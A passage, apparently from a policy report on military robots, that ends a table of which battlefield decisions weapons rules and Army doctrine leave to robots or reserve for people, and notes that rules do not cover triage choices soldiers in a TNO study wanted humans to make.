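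| Who may be an enemy | Marking a figure on the leader's map | Open as advice, but the robot may count as part of a weapon if another machine fires on its report |
| How to reach a target | Homing in on a vehicle a soldier selected | Allowed, because a person chose the target |
| Whom to attack | Firing at any threat in a street | Not banned, but most such weapons need approval from senior officials |
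| What soldiers should do | Sending a team through a door | Outside both texts, though Army doctrine reserves command for people |

A squad leader can therefore let a robot steer, scout, warn and propose, but cannot decide alone to let it choose whom to shoot. The weapons rules do not cover some judgements that could lead to a death. For example, if an unarmed robot has room for one casualty and picks which of two to carry first, it may be deciding who survives. The soldiers in the TNO study wanted people to make that kind of decision, and a unit that agrees will have to require this in its own orders.
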